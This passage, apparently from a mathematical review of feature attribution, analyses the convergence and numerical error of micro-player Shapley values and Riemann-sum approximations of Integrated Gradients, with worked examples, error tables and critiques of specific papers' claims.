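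Separating the interactions helps with reporting but does not change a feature's total. At every position of the sliders, the interactions of all groups and the single-feature effects add up to $g(t) - g(0)$. Because Shapley values are additive, using one game for each group gives the same totals as using a single game on $g$. Theorems about $r$ therefore also apply to the model.

A categorical feature has no halfway point between two categories, so Belahcen and Mussard fill in the missing outputs with a weighted average of the outputs at those categories. This makes the function linear in that feature's slider. If every feature in the group is categorical, $r$ is a multiple of the product of the sliders, and the features share it equally at every $m$, so a finer grid does not change their shares.

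### A closed form

With $k = 3$ features and $m = 10$ steps each, the game has 30 players and $2^{30}$, or about a billion, coalitions. Most of them are duplicates, because only the number of steps taken by each feature matters. Let $p = (p_1,\dots,p_k)$ list these numbers and let $|p|$ be their sum. Write $r_p$ for the surface at that grid point, $n$ for the number of players and $e_i$ for one step of feature $i$. If feature $j$ has $m_j$ steps, Belahcen and Mussard's formula for the share of feature $i$ is

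$$S_i = \sum_{p:\,p_i<m_i} \frac{|p|!\,(n-|p|-1)!}{n!}\Big(\prod_j \binom{m_j}{p_j}\Big)(m_i-p_i)\,\big(r_{p+e_i}-r_p\big).$$

The factor in front of the last bracket is the probability that a random order of the players passes through $p$ and continues with a step of feature $i$. The bracket is the marginal contribution of that step.

With $m$ steps for every feature, the number of terms falls from order $km\,2^{km}$ to order $k(m+1)^k$. For the 30 players, that is 3,993 terms from 1,331 runs of the model. The method uses only the model's outputs, so it works for models without gradients. But the number of runs still grows exponentially in the number of features. Six features and ten steps take $11^6$ runs, or about 1.8 million, whereas a Riemann sum with ten points takes ten gradient evaluations. Belahcen and Mussard consider the formula practical for up to six features at moderate $m$.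 For more than ten features, they sample random orders, which adds sampling error to the error of the grid.

For $x_1x_2^2$, the formula collapses to one line. A step of feature 1 raises $t_1$ by $1/m$, so it earns $(c/m)^2/m$, where $c$ is the number of feature 2's steps that came before it. In a random order, $c$ is equally likely to be any of $0, 1, \dots, m$. Feature 1 has $m$ such steps, so its share is the average of $(c/m)^2$:

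$$S_1 = \frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{c=0}^m \frac{c^2}{m^2} = \frac{2m+1}{6m} = \frac13 + \frac1{6m}.$$

Feature 2 gets the rest, $2/3 - 1/(6m)$. Feature 1's share is 0.5 at $m = 1$, 0.35 at $m = 10$ and 0.3367 at $m = 50$.

For this function, Belahcen and Mussard report that the shares reach 0.333 and 0.667 at $m = 50$, but their formula gives 0.337 and 0.663. Feature 1's share does not round to 0.333 until $m$ exceeds 1,000. The discrepancy is small and does not affect their claim that the shares converge, but it makes the convergence look about twenty times faster than it is.

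### Why the shares tend to the integral

Belahcen and Mussard's Theorem 7 states that if $r$ has continuous partial derivatives on the box, then

$$S_i \to \int_0^1 \frac{\partial r}{\partial t_i}(\tau,\dots,\tau)\,d\tau$$

as the smallest of the $m_j$ tends to infinity. The proof follows a random order of the players from the baseline to the input.

The share of feature $i$ is the expected sum of the changes in $r$ over its steps in such an order. Each step moves from one grid point to the next in direction $i$, so by the mean value theorem it changes $r$ by $1/m_i$ times the partial derivative in that direction at some point between the two. So far this is exact, but the derivatives are evaluated at points scattered through the box.

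The next part of the proof shows that these points lie near the diagonal. Let $C_j(s)$ be the number of feature $j$'s steps among the first $s$ players. The proof uses the bound

$$P\Big(\max_s \Big|\frac{C_j(s)}{m_j} - \frac sn\Big| \ge \varepsilon\Big) \le 2e^{-2m_j\varepsilon^2}.$$

At $m_j = 50$, for example, the probability that slider $j$ ever gets 0.2 ahead of or behind the diagonal is below 4%. A continuous function on a closed box is uniformly continuous, so moving the evaluation points onto the diagonal changes the derivatives by an amount that goes to zero as the grid gets finer.

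It remains to count. Each player in the order belongs to feature $i$ with probability $m_i/n$, and a step of feature $i$ contributes $1/m_i$ times the derivative. Multiplying the two gives $1/n$, and hence

$$S_i = \frac1n\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\frac{\partial r}{\partial t_i}\Big(\frac sn,\dots,\frac sn\Big) + o(1),$$

where $o(1)$ stands for an error that tends to zero. The sum is a Riemann sum for the integral, which completes the proof.

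The theorem requires every feature to have many steps. For $x_1x_2^2$, feature 1's share does not depend on the number of its own steps. Cutting $x_1$ into a million steps while $x_2$ moves in one step leaves both shares at 1/2.

Game theorists knew a more general result decades earlier. In *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, Neyman (2001) gives each player $j$ a list of weights $w_j$, with each weight summing to 1 over all players. The worth of a group is $f$ applied to its total weights, where $f$ has continuous partial derivatives. If all the players are small enough, the Shapley value of player $j$ differs from the integral of $f$'s slope in direction $w_j$ along the diagonal by at most $\varepsilon$ times the player's size. Theorem 7 is the case in which each player moves a single feature by $1/m_i$, but in general the steps may differ in length and move several features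 at once. Neyman derives this result from proofs by Kannai in 1966 and Dubey in 1980. Neyman and Smorodinsky (2004), in *Asymptotic Values of Vector Measure Games*, also credit Kannai with the idea of defining the value of an infinite game as a limit of finite ones.

Both theorems assume a continuous gradient. Belahcen and Mussard say that multilayer perceptrons, the basic type of neural network, satisfy this assumption. This is true if the network uses a smooth activation function such as the sigmoid, but a ReLU network has corners where its gradient is discontinuous. Belahcen and Mussard exclude tree models from the theorem.

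### How fast the shares converge

Neither theorem specifies how large $m$ must be. Outside the theorem, Belahcen and Mussard remark that the Riemann sum converges at rate $O(1/n)$, which may also depend on how regular the model is. But the error of the Riemann sum at the end of the proof is only part of the error in the share. For $x_1x_2^2$ with $m = 10$, that sum is 0.309, below the limit of 1/3, while the share is 0.35, above the limit. The difference comes from the $o(1)$ term, which collects the effects of departures from the diagonal, so a convergence rate for the shares has to include this term.

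Bernstein polynomials give a way to do this. They approximate a function from its values on an even grid. With one variable, the polynomial for $f$ is

$$B_mf(q) = \sum_{c=0}^m f\Big(\frac cm\Big)\binom mc q^c(1-q)^{m-c},$$

the expected value of $f$ at the fraction of successes in $m$ trials with success probability $q$. With several variables, each has its own independent trials. Now let every step in the micro-player game arrive at a random time between 0 and 1, as in the proof of Owen's result. At time $\tau$, each step has arrived with probability $\tau$, so the number of arrived steps of each feature is a number of successes. It follows that

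$$S_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial B_mr}{\partial t_i}(\tau,\dots,\tau)\,d\tau .$$

The micro-player share therefore equals the Aumann-Shapley value of the Bernstein polynomial of $r$, and the rate of convergence depends on how well the derivatives of this polynomial approximate those of $r$.

For one variable, the answer is classical. The dissertation *Simultaneous Approximation by the Bernstein Operator* attributes to Chlodowsky, Wigert and Lorentz the result that the polynomial's derivative of any order converges uniformly if the function has that many continuous derivatives. The same is true for several variables, which yields a second proof of Theorem 7, again without a rate. Gonska and Raşa (2009), in *Asymptotic Behaviour of Differentiated Bernstein Polynomials*, sharpen a theorem of Floater that does give one. If $f$ has three continuous derivatives, then

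$$m\big[(B_mf)'(x) - f'(x)\big] \to \tfrac12\frac{d}{dx}\big[x(1-x)f''(x)\big]$$

uniformly, so the derivative's error is of order $1/m$.

The argument extends to several features. The derivative of $B_mr$ at time $\tau$ is the expected value of $\partial r/\partial t_i$ at a random point $Z$ near the diagonal. For every other feature, the coordinate of $Z$ is the fraction of steps that have arrived, which has mean $\tau$ and variance $\tau(1-\tau)/m$. For feature $i$, it is a random position within the step that is being taken, which shifts the mean by $(\tfrac12 - \tau)/m$. The typical distance of $Z$ from the diagonal is thus of order $1/\sqrt m$. But if $r$ has three continuous derivatives, one can expand $\partial r/\partial t_i$ to second order around the diagonal. Deviations in opposite directions cancel in the first-order term, except for the small shift in the mean, and the second-order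 term is proportional to the variance. This gives

$$S_i - \int_0^1\frac{\partial r}{\partial t_i}\,d\tau = \frac1m\int_0^1\Big[\big(\tfrac12-\tau\big)\frac{\partial^2r}{\partial t_i^2} + \tfrac12\tau(1-\tau)\sum_j\frac{\partial^3r}{\partial t_j^2\,\partial t_i}\Big]d\tau + o\Big(\frac1m\Big),$$

with all derivatives taken on the diagonal. For feature 1 in $t_1t_2^2$, the only derivative on the right that is not zero is $\partial^3r/\partial t_2^2\partial t_1 = 2$. The integral of $\tau(1-\tau)$ is 1/6, which reproduces the error of $1/(6m)$. So three continuous derivatives are enough for order $1/m$, and the remark about the rate holds for such models.

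With less smoothness, the cancellation can fail. Suppose only that the gradient is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two points. The error is then at most $L$ times the expected distance of $Z$ from the diagonal, roughly $L\sqrt k/(2\sqrt m)$. The function

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \tfrac12(x_1-x_2)\,|x_1-x_2|$$

shows that the error can really be of order $1/\sqrt m$. Its partial derivatives are $|x_1-x_2|$ and $-|x_1-x_2|$. They are continuous and Lipschitz, so Theorem 7 applies. On the diagonal from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ both are zero, so the Aumann-Shapley value of each feature is 0, and a Riemann sum along the path gets this right with a single point.

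The micro-player game, played directly on $f$, approaches 0 slowly. At $m = 1$, feature 1 earns 1/2 if it moves first, because the output rises from 0 to 1/2. It also earns 1/2 if it moves second, because the output rises from −1/2 to 0. Its share is therefore 1/2. At $m = 2$ it is 1/3. Counting the orders for general $m$ gives

$$S_1 = \frac{4^m}{4m\binom{2m}{m}} \approx \frac{\sqrt\pi}{4\sqrt m} \approx \frac{0.44}{\sqrt m},$$

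and feature 2 gets the same amount with a minus sign. Every step of feature 1 raises the output, whether feature 1 is ahead of feature 2 or behind it, so deviations on the two sides of the diagonal add up.

| Steps per feature $m$ | Share of feature 1 in $x_1x_2^2$ (limit 0.3333) | Share of feature 1 in $\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)\lvert x_1-x_2\rvert$ (limit 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| 2 | 0.4167 | 0.3333 |
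| 10 | 0.3500 | 0.1419 |
| 50 | 0.3367 | 0.0628 |
| 1,000 | 0.3335 | 0.0140 |

Getting the error below 0.01 takes 17 steps per feature for $x_1x_2^2$ and almost 2,000 for the other function. Convergence can be slower still if the gradient is continuous but not Lipschitz, and continuity alone guarantees no particular rate. For example, replacing $f$ with $\operatorname{sign}(x_1-x_2)\,|x_1-x_2|^{1.2}$ gives an error of order $m^{-0.1}$, so a thousand times as many steps would only halve it.

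### The stopping rule

Users have to choose $m$ without knowing the limit. They cannot use the completeness gap, because in this game it is zero at every $m$. Belahcen and Mussard instead increase $m$ until no feature's share changes by more than a set tolerance over a few refinements in a row. They suggest a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points and three refinements, and report that the rule stopped at 5 to 15 steps for every model they tested.

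For $x_1x_2^2$, going from $m$ to $m+1$ steps changes the shares by $1/(6m(m+1))$. This is 0.107 percentage points from 12 to 13 steps and 0.092 from 13 to 14. The changes from 14 to 15 and from 15 to 16 are smaller, so the rule stops at $m = 16$. Feature 1's share is then 0.3438, which is still 1.04 percentage points too high, about ten times the tolerance. Getting the error below 0.1 percentage points would take 167 steps.

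The rule stops early because the change between neighbouring grids can be much smaller than the distance to the limit. If the error is $c/m$, the change from one $m$ to the next is about $c/m^2$. This change falls below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ near $m = \sqrt{c/\varepsilon}$, where the error is still about $\sqrt{c\varepsilon}$. With a tolerance ten times stricter, 0.01 percentage points, the rule stops at $m = 44$ with an error of 0.38 points, so the error shrinks by a factor of less than three. For the function that converges more slowly, the rule with a tolerance of 0.001 stops at $m = 40$, where feature 1 still has a share of 0.070 instead of 0.

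When the error is of order $1/m$, the error remaining at $m$ is about $m-1$ times the change from $m-1$ to $m$, so one can compare this product, rather than the change itself, with the tolerance. One can also remove the leading error by doubling the shares at $2m$ and subtracting those at $m$. For $x_1x_2^2$ with one and two steps, this gives $2 \times 5/12 - 1/2 = 1/3$, which is exact. Both corrections depend on the $1/m$ rate. For $\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)|x_1-x_2|$, the same calculation gives 1/6, which is half the value at $m = 2$ but still far from the exact value of 0.

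### Points in space as players

The players can also be the parts of a region. In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) explain neural operators, networks that take a function as input and return another. For example, a neural operator can predict the temperature along a rod from the temperatures a minute earlier, whether they were measured at 128 points or 1,024. An ordinary Shapley value would treat each grid point as a player, so the game would change with the grid. Stiller and colleagues want one attribution for the rod, a density they can integrate over any stretch of it.

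They cover the region with smooth masks $\eta_i$, functions between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 everywhere. Let $\bar u$ be the baseline function, $h$ the difference between the input and the baseline, and $F$ the output at one chosen point. A coalition $S$ is a part of the region, and its worth is

$$v(S) = F\Big(\bar u + \sum_i \mu_i(S)\,\eta_i h\Big) - F(\bar u),$$

where $\mu_i(S)$ is the fraction of mask $i$ that lies in $S$. If $F$ has a continuous derivative, the game has a unique Aumann-Shapley value, which the diagonal formula gives. Stiller and colleagues prove that a common architecture, the Fourier neural operator, meets this condition when its activation function is smooth.

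A refining-partition theorem connects this value to finite games. Suppose we divide the region into cells, treat each cell as a player and compute the Shapley values. We then keep dividing the cells so that they eventually separate all parts of the region. For any fixed part $T$ that is a union of cells from the start, the sum of the Shapley values of its cells tends to the Aumann-Shapley value of $T$. Each cell contributes its share of each mask, so for a fixed set of masks this is Neyman's setting again, with many small players and a smooth function of finitely many weights.

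Stiller and colleagues use the theorem to justify training a second network, the explainer, on finite games at several grid sizes. They acknowledge a gap between the theorem, which concerns one fixed set of masks, and their method, which defines new masks for every grid, roughly one per grid point, because this worked best. With these masks, a cell switches its own mask from baseline to input in a single move.

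This gap can change the limit. One example has a baseline of zero and a smooth operator whose output is the mean of $u$ times the mean of $u^2$. The input $h$ is 1 on the left half of the region and 3 on the right half, apart from narrow transitions. Its mean is 2 and its mean square is 5, so the output is 10. The diagonal formula attributes 1.5 to the left half. With one mask per grid point, the random-order Shapley value of the left half is 1.75 on every grid, however fine. The values differ because a random order keeps the function's averages close to those on the diagonal, but not the function itself. When half of the cells have switched, the function jumps between 0 and $h$, whereas the midpoint of the straight line is $h/2$. Both have a mean of about 1, but the mean square is about 2.5 for the jagged function and 1.25 for $h/2$.

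Stiller and colleagues provide evidence on how much this matters for trained operators by comparing Integrated Gradients, computed with 50 steps, with sampled estimates of the finite Shapley values. On Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the median correlation is 0.999 with 64 grid points, 0.997 with 256 and 0.958 with 1,024. On the shallow-water equations it is 0.729, 0.915 and 0.898. The agreement is mostly good but does not improve steadily as the grid gets finer. Part of the decline on the finest grids is probably noise, because the number of model runs used for sampling stayed at 300,000 while the number of players grew. Stiller and colleagues attribute the good results of Integrated Gradients to the games being close to additive, since the choice of masks makes no difference in an additive game.

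For Burgers' equation, they also plot Shapley values for 32 and 128 players, multiplied by the number of players, and these approach the explainer's density as the grid gets finer. But the explainer learned from finite games of the same kind, so in the example above it would learn 1.75 too. A test against a known density avoids this circularity. For the heat equation, the explainer reproduces the exact density, which is a bump around the chosen point, scaled by the initial temperatures. But the heat equation is linear, so its game is additive and this test cannot distinguish the two limits.

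## Error bounds for the Riemann sum by smoothness of the model

A Riemann sum asks less of a model than the micro-player game, because its grid points all lie on the straight-line path. Its error depends only on the integrand of each feature,

$$h_i(t) = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big),$$

a function of one variable whose integral from 0 to 1 is $\phi_i$. Textbooks on numerical analysis give the error of every standard rule for such integrals in terms of the integrand's derivatives. For attributions, the remaining question is how smooth the integrand is for a given model.

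### Six rules

In the table, $h$ is the integrand of one feature and $m$ is the grid resolution.

| Rule | Formula | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Left | $\frac1m\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} h\big(\frac km\big)$ | $m$ |
| Right | $\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m} h\big(\frac km\big)$ | $m$ |
| Midpoint | $\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m} h\big(\frac{k-1/2}{m}\big)$ | $m$ |
| Trapezoid | Average of left and right | $m+1$ |
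| Simpson | $\frac23$ midpoint $+\ \frac13$ trapezoid | $2m+1$ |
| Gauss-Legendre | $\sum_{k=1}^n w_k\,h(t_k)$ with special points and weights | $n$ |

The sum that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed is the right-endpoint rule. The trapezoid rule replaces $h$ on each interval with the straight line between its values at the two ends, and Simpson's rule replaces it with the parabola through its values at the ends and the midpoint.

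Gauss-Legendre quadrature sets both the positions and the weights of the points. With $n$ points, this gives $2n$ numbers to choose, enough to integrate every polynomial of degree up to $2n-1$ exactly. For $n=2$, the points are $\tfrac12 \pm \tfrac{1}{2\sqrt3}$, or about 0.211 and 0.789, and both weights are 1/2.

### Bounds for smooth integrands

Suppose $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, so that $|h(s)-h(t)| \le L|s-t|$. On an interval that starts at $a$, the left rule replaces $h(t)$ with $h(a)$, which is wrong by at most $L(t-a)$. Integrating this over a width of $1/m$ gives at most $L/(2m^2)$, and there are $m$ intervals, so

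$$\Big|\int_0^1 h(t)\,dt - \frac1m\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}h\Big(\frac km\Big)\Big| \le \frac{L}{2m}.$$

The right rule has the same bound, with distances measured from the other end, so its order of convergence is 1. No better bound is possible in terms of $L$ alone, because the error for $h(t) = Lt$ equals this bound.

*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) replaces the constant $L$ with the slope at each grid point. A Taylor expansion suggests that the error of the left rule is at most about half the sum of $|h'|$ times the squared interval length, and the method spaces its points unevenly to reduce this quantity. Because the expansion drops the higher-order terms, this estimate can be smaller than the true error. For $h(t)=t^2$ and ten equal intervals, the estimate is 0.045 and the true error is 0.048.

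The midpoint rule does better because its errors cancel within each interval. Let $c$ be the middle of an interval. If $h$ has a continuous second derivative, then

$$h(t) = h(c) + h'(c)(t-c) + \tfrac12 h''(\xi)(t-c)^2$$

for some $\xi$ in the interval. The linear term integrates to zero, because it is as far above zero on one side of $c$ as below it on the other. The integral of $(t-c)^2$ over a width of $1/m$ is $1/(12m^3)$. Halving this and adding up $m$ intervals gives

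$$\text{midpoint error} \le \frac{\max|h''|}{24m^2}.$$

For the trapezoid rule, the distance between $h$ and the straight line joining its endpoints on the interval $[a,b]$ is $\tfrac12|h''(\xi)|(t-a)(b-t)$, and the same calculation gives a bound of $\max|h''|/(12m^2)$, twice the midpoint bound. For small intervals, the two errors have opposite signs, and the trapezoid error is about twice as large. On a convex integrand, for example, the midpoint rule is too low and the trapezoid rule is too high. Simpson's rule gives the midpoint rule twice the weight of the trapezoid rule so that these errors cancel. The remaining error is at most $\max|h''''|/(2880m^4)$, provided that $h$ has four continuous derivatives. Simpson's rule is exact for polynomials up to degree 3 because their fourth derivative is zero.

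The integrand of $x_1$ in the model $x_1x_2^2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, is $t^2$. Its integral is 1/3.

| Rule | $m=10$ | Error | $m=100$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.285 | −0.0483 | 0.32835 | −0.00498 |
| Right | 0.385 | +0.0517 | 0.33835 | +0.00502 |
| Trapezoid | 0.335 | +0.00167 | 0.33335 | +0.0000167 |
| Midpoint | 0.3325 | −0.00083 | 0.333325 | −0.0000083 |
| Simpson | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

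Using ten times as many intervals reduces the errors of the left and right rules to about a tenth, and those of the midpoint and trapezoid rules to a hundredth. The slope of $t^2$ reaches 2 only at the end of the path, so $L/(2m)$ overstates the left error by a factor of about two. The second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the midpoint and trapezoid errors equal their bounds. To get within 5% of this integral, the midpoint rule needs three gradient evaluations and the right rule needs 31. Both rules use one gradient per interval, so switching between them adds no gradient evaluations for a given $m$.

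### Analytic integrands

When $h$ has $2n$ continuous derivatives, the error of Gauss-Legendre quadrature with $n$ points is at most

$$\frac{(n!)^4}{(2n+1)\,\big((2n)!\big)^3}\,\max\big|h^{(2n)}\big| .$$

The factor in front of the derivative is $1/4320$ for two points and about one in two million for three. The bound improves with more points only if the high derivatives grow more slowly than this factor shrinks. If the integrand $h$ is analytic, we can determine how fast the error shrinks by treating $t$ as a complex number. Suppose $h$ is analytic and bounded inside an ellipse with foci at 0 and 1, and the lengths of the ellipse's two axes add up to $\rho$. Then the error shrinks at least as fast as $\rho^{-2n}$. Each extra point divides this bound by $\rho^2$, so the bound falls faster than any fixed power of $1/n$.

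An integrand from *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates both the speed and its limits. The paper divides statistics of a social network among its users. One statistic is $\log(1+abc)$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the users' average reach, activity and resonance. From a baseline of zero, each user's integrand is a multiple of

$$\frac{t^2}{1+Ht^3}, \qquad\text{with integral}\qquad \frac{\log(1+H)}{3H},$$

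where $H$ is the final value of $abc$. For $H=1$, the integral is 0.231049. Gauss-Legendre quadrature gives 0.230769 with two points and 0.231041 with three, and the midpoint rule needs about 35 points to match the latter.

The denominator is zero where $t^3=-1/H$. For $H=1$, the zeros closest to the path are $0.5\pm0.87i$, far enough away that each extra Gauss-Legendre point eventually divides the error by about 14. For $H=1{,}000$, the closest zeros are $0.05\pm0.087i$, and each extra point only roughly halves the error. Both integrands are analytic, but a coarse grid misses the second one's sharp bend near the baseline.

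### A corner in the model

The next example is a single ReLU, $f = \max(0, x_1+x_2-\tfrac43)$, again from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The output stays at zero until $t=2/3$ and then rises to 2/3. Both partial derivatives jump from 0 to 1 at $t=2/3$, so each feature's attribution is 1/3. Each Riemann sum equals the total weight of the grid points beyond $t=2/3$.

| Rule | $m=10$ | Error | $m=100$ | Error |
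|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.3 | −1/30 | 0.33 | −1/300 |
| Right | 0.4 | +1/15 | 0.34 | +1/150 |
| Midpoint | 0.3 | −1/30 | 0.33 | −1/300 |
| Trapezoid | 0.35 | +1/60 | 0.335 | +1/600 |
| Simpson | 0.3167 | −1/60 | 0.3317 | −1/600 |

Every error is exactly ten times smaller at $m=100$, so all five rules have order 1. The advantage of the higher-order rules has gone.

This happens because the whole error comes from the one interval where the integrand jumps. The integrand is constant on every other interval, so all the rules are exact there. If the integrand jumps by $J$ after a fraction $\theta$ of the interval, the left rule uses the value before the jump and has error $-(1-\theta)J/m$. The right rule uses the value after the jump and has error $\theta J/m$. The trapezoid error is their average, $(\theta-\tfrac12)J/m$, and the midpoint error equals whichever of the left and right errors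 is smaller in magnitude. Increasing $m$ narrows the interval but does not shrink the jump. Both grids have $J=1$ and $\theta=2/3$, and substituting these values gives the errors in the table.

Any rule that evaluates the integrand at $m$ fixed points has a worst-case error of at least $J/(2(m+1))$ when the integrand can jump by $J$. The points leave a gap of at least $1/(m+1)$ somewhere on the path. Two integrands that differ only in whether they jump at the start or the end of this gap have the same values at all the points, so the rule gives the same answer for both. Their integrals differ by at least $J/(m+1)$, so its error is at least half that for one of them. The midpoint rule's worst error is $J/(2m)$, which is close to the smallest possible.

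Gauss-Legendre quadrature can be less accurate than evenly spaced points. For this integrand, it gives 0.352 with ten points. With 50 points, the default in Captum, it gives 0.347, an error of 4%, whereas the midpoint rule with 50 points gives 0.340. Gauss-Legendre points are closer together near the ends of the path and farther apart in the interior. Around $t=2/3$, the 50 points are about 0.03 apart, compared with 0.02 for the midpoint rule.

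The error also no longer falls steadily as $m$ grows. With $m=12$, the corner lies exactly between two intervals and the midpoint rule gives 1/3. With $m=13$, it gives $4/13$, or about 0.308, and the completeness gap rises from 0 to 0.051. A tiny gap at one grid resolution may therefore be a coincidence. The slope-based estimate from *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* does not detect this error, because the slope of this integrand is zero wherever it is defined.

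The path may cross many of a ReLU network's corners. If $V$ is the sum of the absolute jumps in one feature's integrand, the midpoint error is at most $V/(2m)$. This worst case assumes that all the errors have the same sign. If the corners fall at unrelated places within their intervals, the errors mostly cancel, and $N$ jumps of size $J$ give a typical error of about $J\sqrt N/(m\sqrt{12})$. The error is still first order in $1/m$, but the constant is much smaller than in the worst case.

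These error bounds assume that the model's output is continuous. If the output jumps, as in a decision tree, the gradient does not reflect the jump, so the Riemann sum misses it however fine the grid.

### From the model to the integrand

Let $\Delta = x-x'$ be the total change in the input. Differentiating $h_i$ along the path gives

$$h_i'(t) = \Delta_i\sum_j \Delta_j\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}, \qquad h_i''(t) = \Delta_i\sum_{j,k}\Delta_j\Delta_k\,\frac{\partial^3 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}.$$

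The integrand $h_i$ contains one derivative of the model $f$, so each bound needs one more derivative of $f$ than of $h_i$. If the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of $f$ has norm at most $M$ along the path, then $|h_i'|\le M|\Delta_i|\,\|\Delta\|$. The left and right rules therefore approximate each attribution with an error of at most $M|\Delta_i|\,\|\Delta\|/(2m)$.

The error in the sum of all attributions is at most $M\|\Delta\|^2/(2m)$. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* states this bound for the right rule, with the Lipschitz constant of the gradient in place of $M$. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* proves it for the left rule and also for curved paths. The proof expands the output to first order at each grid point. The linear terms add up to the sum of the computed attributions, the output differences telescope to $f(x)-f(x')$,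 and the remainder at each step is at most $\tfrac12M$ times the squared step length. This bounds the completeness gap but not the error in each feature's attribution.

Because the length is squared, a baseline twice as far away may require four times as many points for the same absolute error, but the relative error need not grow. For $x_1x_2^2$, moving the input from $(1,1)$ to $(2,2)$ multiplies the attributions and their errors by eight, so the relative errors stay the same.

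Distance does not affect the error for a ReLU network with a zero baseline and no bias terms, the constants that each unit adds to its weighted sum. Scaling the input by $t$ scales every unit by $t$, so no unit switches on or off along the path after the start. The gradient is therefore constant, and a single evaluation anywhere after the start gives the exact attributions. In ordinary ReLU networks with a zero baseline, the biases make the path cross corners. In the example above, the bias of $-4/3$ keeps the unit off until $t=2/3$.

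For second-order accuracy, bounded second derivatives of the model are not enough. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* states the midpoint bound correctly in terms of $h''$ but then concludes that the error is of order $1/m^2$ whenever the model's second derivatives with respect to each feature are bounded. As the formula for $h_i''$ shows, the bound involves third derivatives. A model with one feature and the integrand

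$$h(t)=\sum_{k\ge1}\frac{\cos(2\pi\,3^k t)}{3^k k^2}$$

has a continuous and bounded second derivative. Its exact attribution is 0, but with $m=3^K$ intervals the midpoint rule errs by at least $1/(mK^2)$, which shrinks much more slowly than $1/m^2$. The mistake does not affect the paper's own smooth statistics, such as $\log(1+abc)$, which have third derivatives too.

A neural network's smoothness depends mostly on its activation function. ReLUs and max pooling produce jumps in the integrand. ELU, which equals $z$ above zero and $e^z-1$ below, has a continuous derivative whose slope jumps from 1 to 0 at $z=0$, so the integrand has kinks instead of jumps. A kink where the slope changes by $J$ adds an error of at most $J/(8m^2)$ to the midpoint or trapezoid rule. Both rules still converge at order 2, but Simpson's rule drops from order 4 to order 2. Sigmoid, tanh, GELU and softplus are analytic,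 and so are networks built from them and other analytic operations.

These results show how fast the error falls as $m$ grows, but usually not how large $m$ must be for a particular network. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* acknowledges that the Lipschitz constants of its model are not directly known, and the same is true of most large networks.

### Softplus and the cost of sharpness

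Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big),$$

that approaches $\max(0,z)$ as the sharpness $\beta$ grows. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, use it to measure interactions between pairs of features. Their method, integrated Hessians, applies Integrated Gradients to its own output and asks how much feature $j$ contributed to the attribution of feature $i$. For two different features, the answer is

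$$\Gamma_{ij} = \Delta_i\Delta_j\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 uv\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\big(x'+uv\,\Delta\big)\,du\,dv .$$

In a ReLU network, the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so this formula would give zero for every interaction. Janizek and colleagues replace every ReLU in the trained network with softplus, without retraining.

They prove that for a network with one layer, $f(x)=\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(w^\top x)$, and $d$ features, a number of points

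$$k \le O\!\left(\frac{d\beta^2}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

is enough to bring the error below $\varepsilon$. Doubling the sharpness thus quadruples the number of points that the theorem guarantees to be enough. For deeper networks their support is empirical.

The factor $\beta^2$ comes from the derivatives of softplus. The first derivative is the sigmoid $\sigma(\beta z)$, which lies between 0 and 1. The second derivative, which appears in the integral, is a spike of height $\beta/4$ and width proportional to $1/\beta$, so its sides have a slope of up to about $0.1\beta^2$. With this slope as $L$ in the bound $L/(2m)$, the number of points required in each direction of the double integral is proportional to $\beta^2/\varepsilon$.

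For one layer, this guarantee is looser than necessary. The error of a left or right sum is also at most $1/m$ times the total amount by which the integrand rises and falls. For a spike of height $\beta/4$, that total is about $\beta/2$, so a number of points proportional to $\beta$ in each direction is enough. For ordinary attributions, the integrand contains $\sigma(\beta z)$, which rises by at most 1 however sharp the softplus is, so the number of points needed has a limit that does not depend on $\beta$.

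Janizek and colleagues report that fewer than 300 samples, and often about 50, were generally enough for the interactions to add up approximately to the change in output. They add that larger models and inputs with more features usually need more samples.

The corner example shows what smoothing does to an ordinary attribution. Replacing the ReLU in $\max(0,x_1+x_2-\tfrac43)$ with softplus gives the following results for the midpoint rule:

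| Sharpness $\beta$ | Exact share of each feature | Error at $m=10$ | Error at $m=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4235 | 0.00005 | 0.0000005 |
| 10 | 0.3334 | 0.00004 | 0.0000001 |
| 100 | 0.3333 | 0.030 | 0.000003 |
| ReLU | 0.3333 | 0.033 | 0.0033 |

At $\beta=10$, smoothing changes the exact share by only 0.00006, and the error with ten midpoints is about a thousandth of the error for the ReLU. At $\beta=100$, the bend is so narrow that none of the ten points falls within it, and smoothing barely helps until the grid is finer. At $\beta=1$, the sum is accurate, but the share is 0.42 instead of 0.33 because the smoothed model is a noticeably different function.

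Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that a smoothed network's attributions approach the original ones as $\beta$ grows, but their proof gives no rate, so it does not indicate how large $\beta$ must be. A user who smooths a network therefore has to check that the attributions have not changed much, and also that the sum is accurate.

### Random grid points

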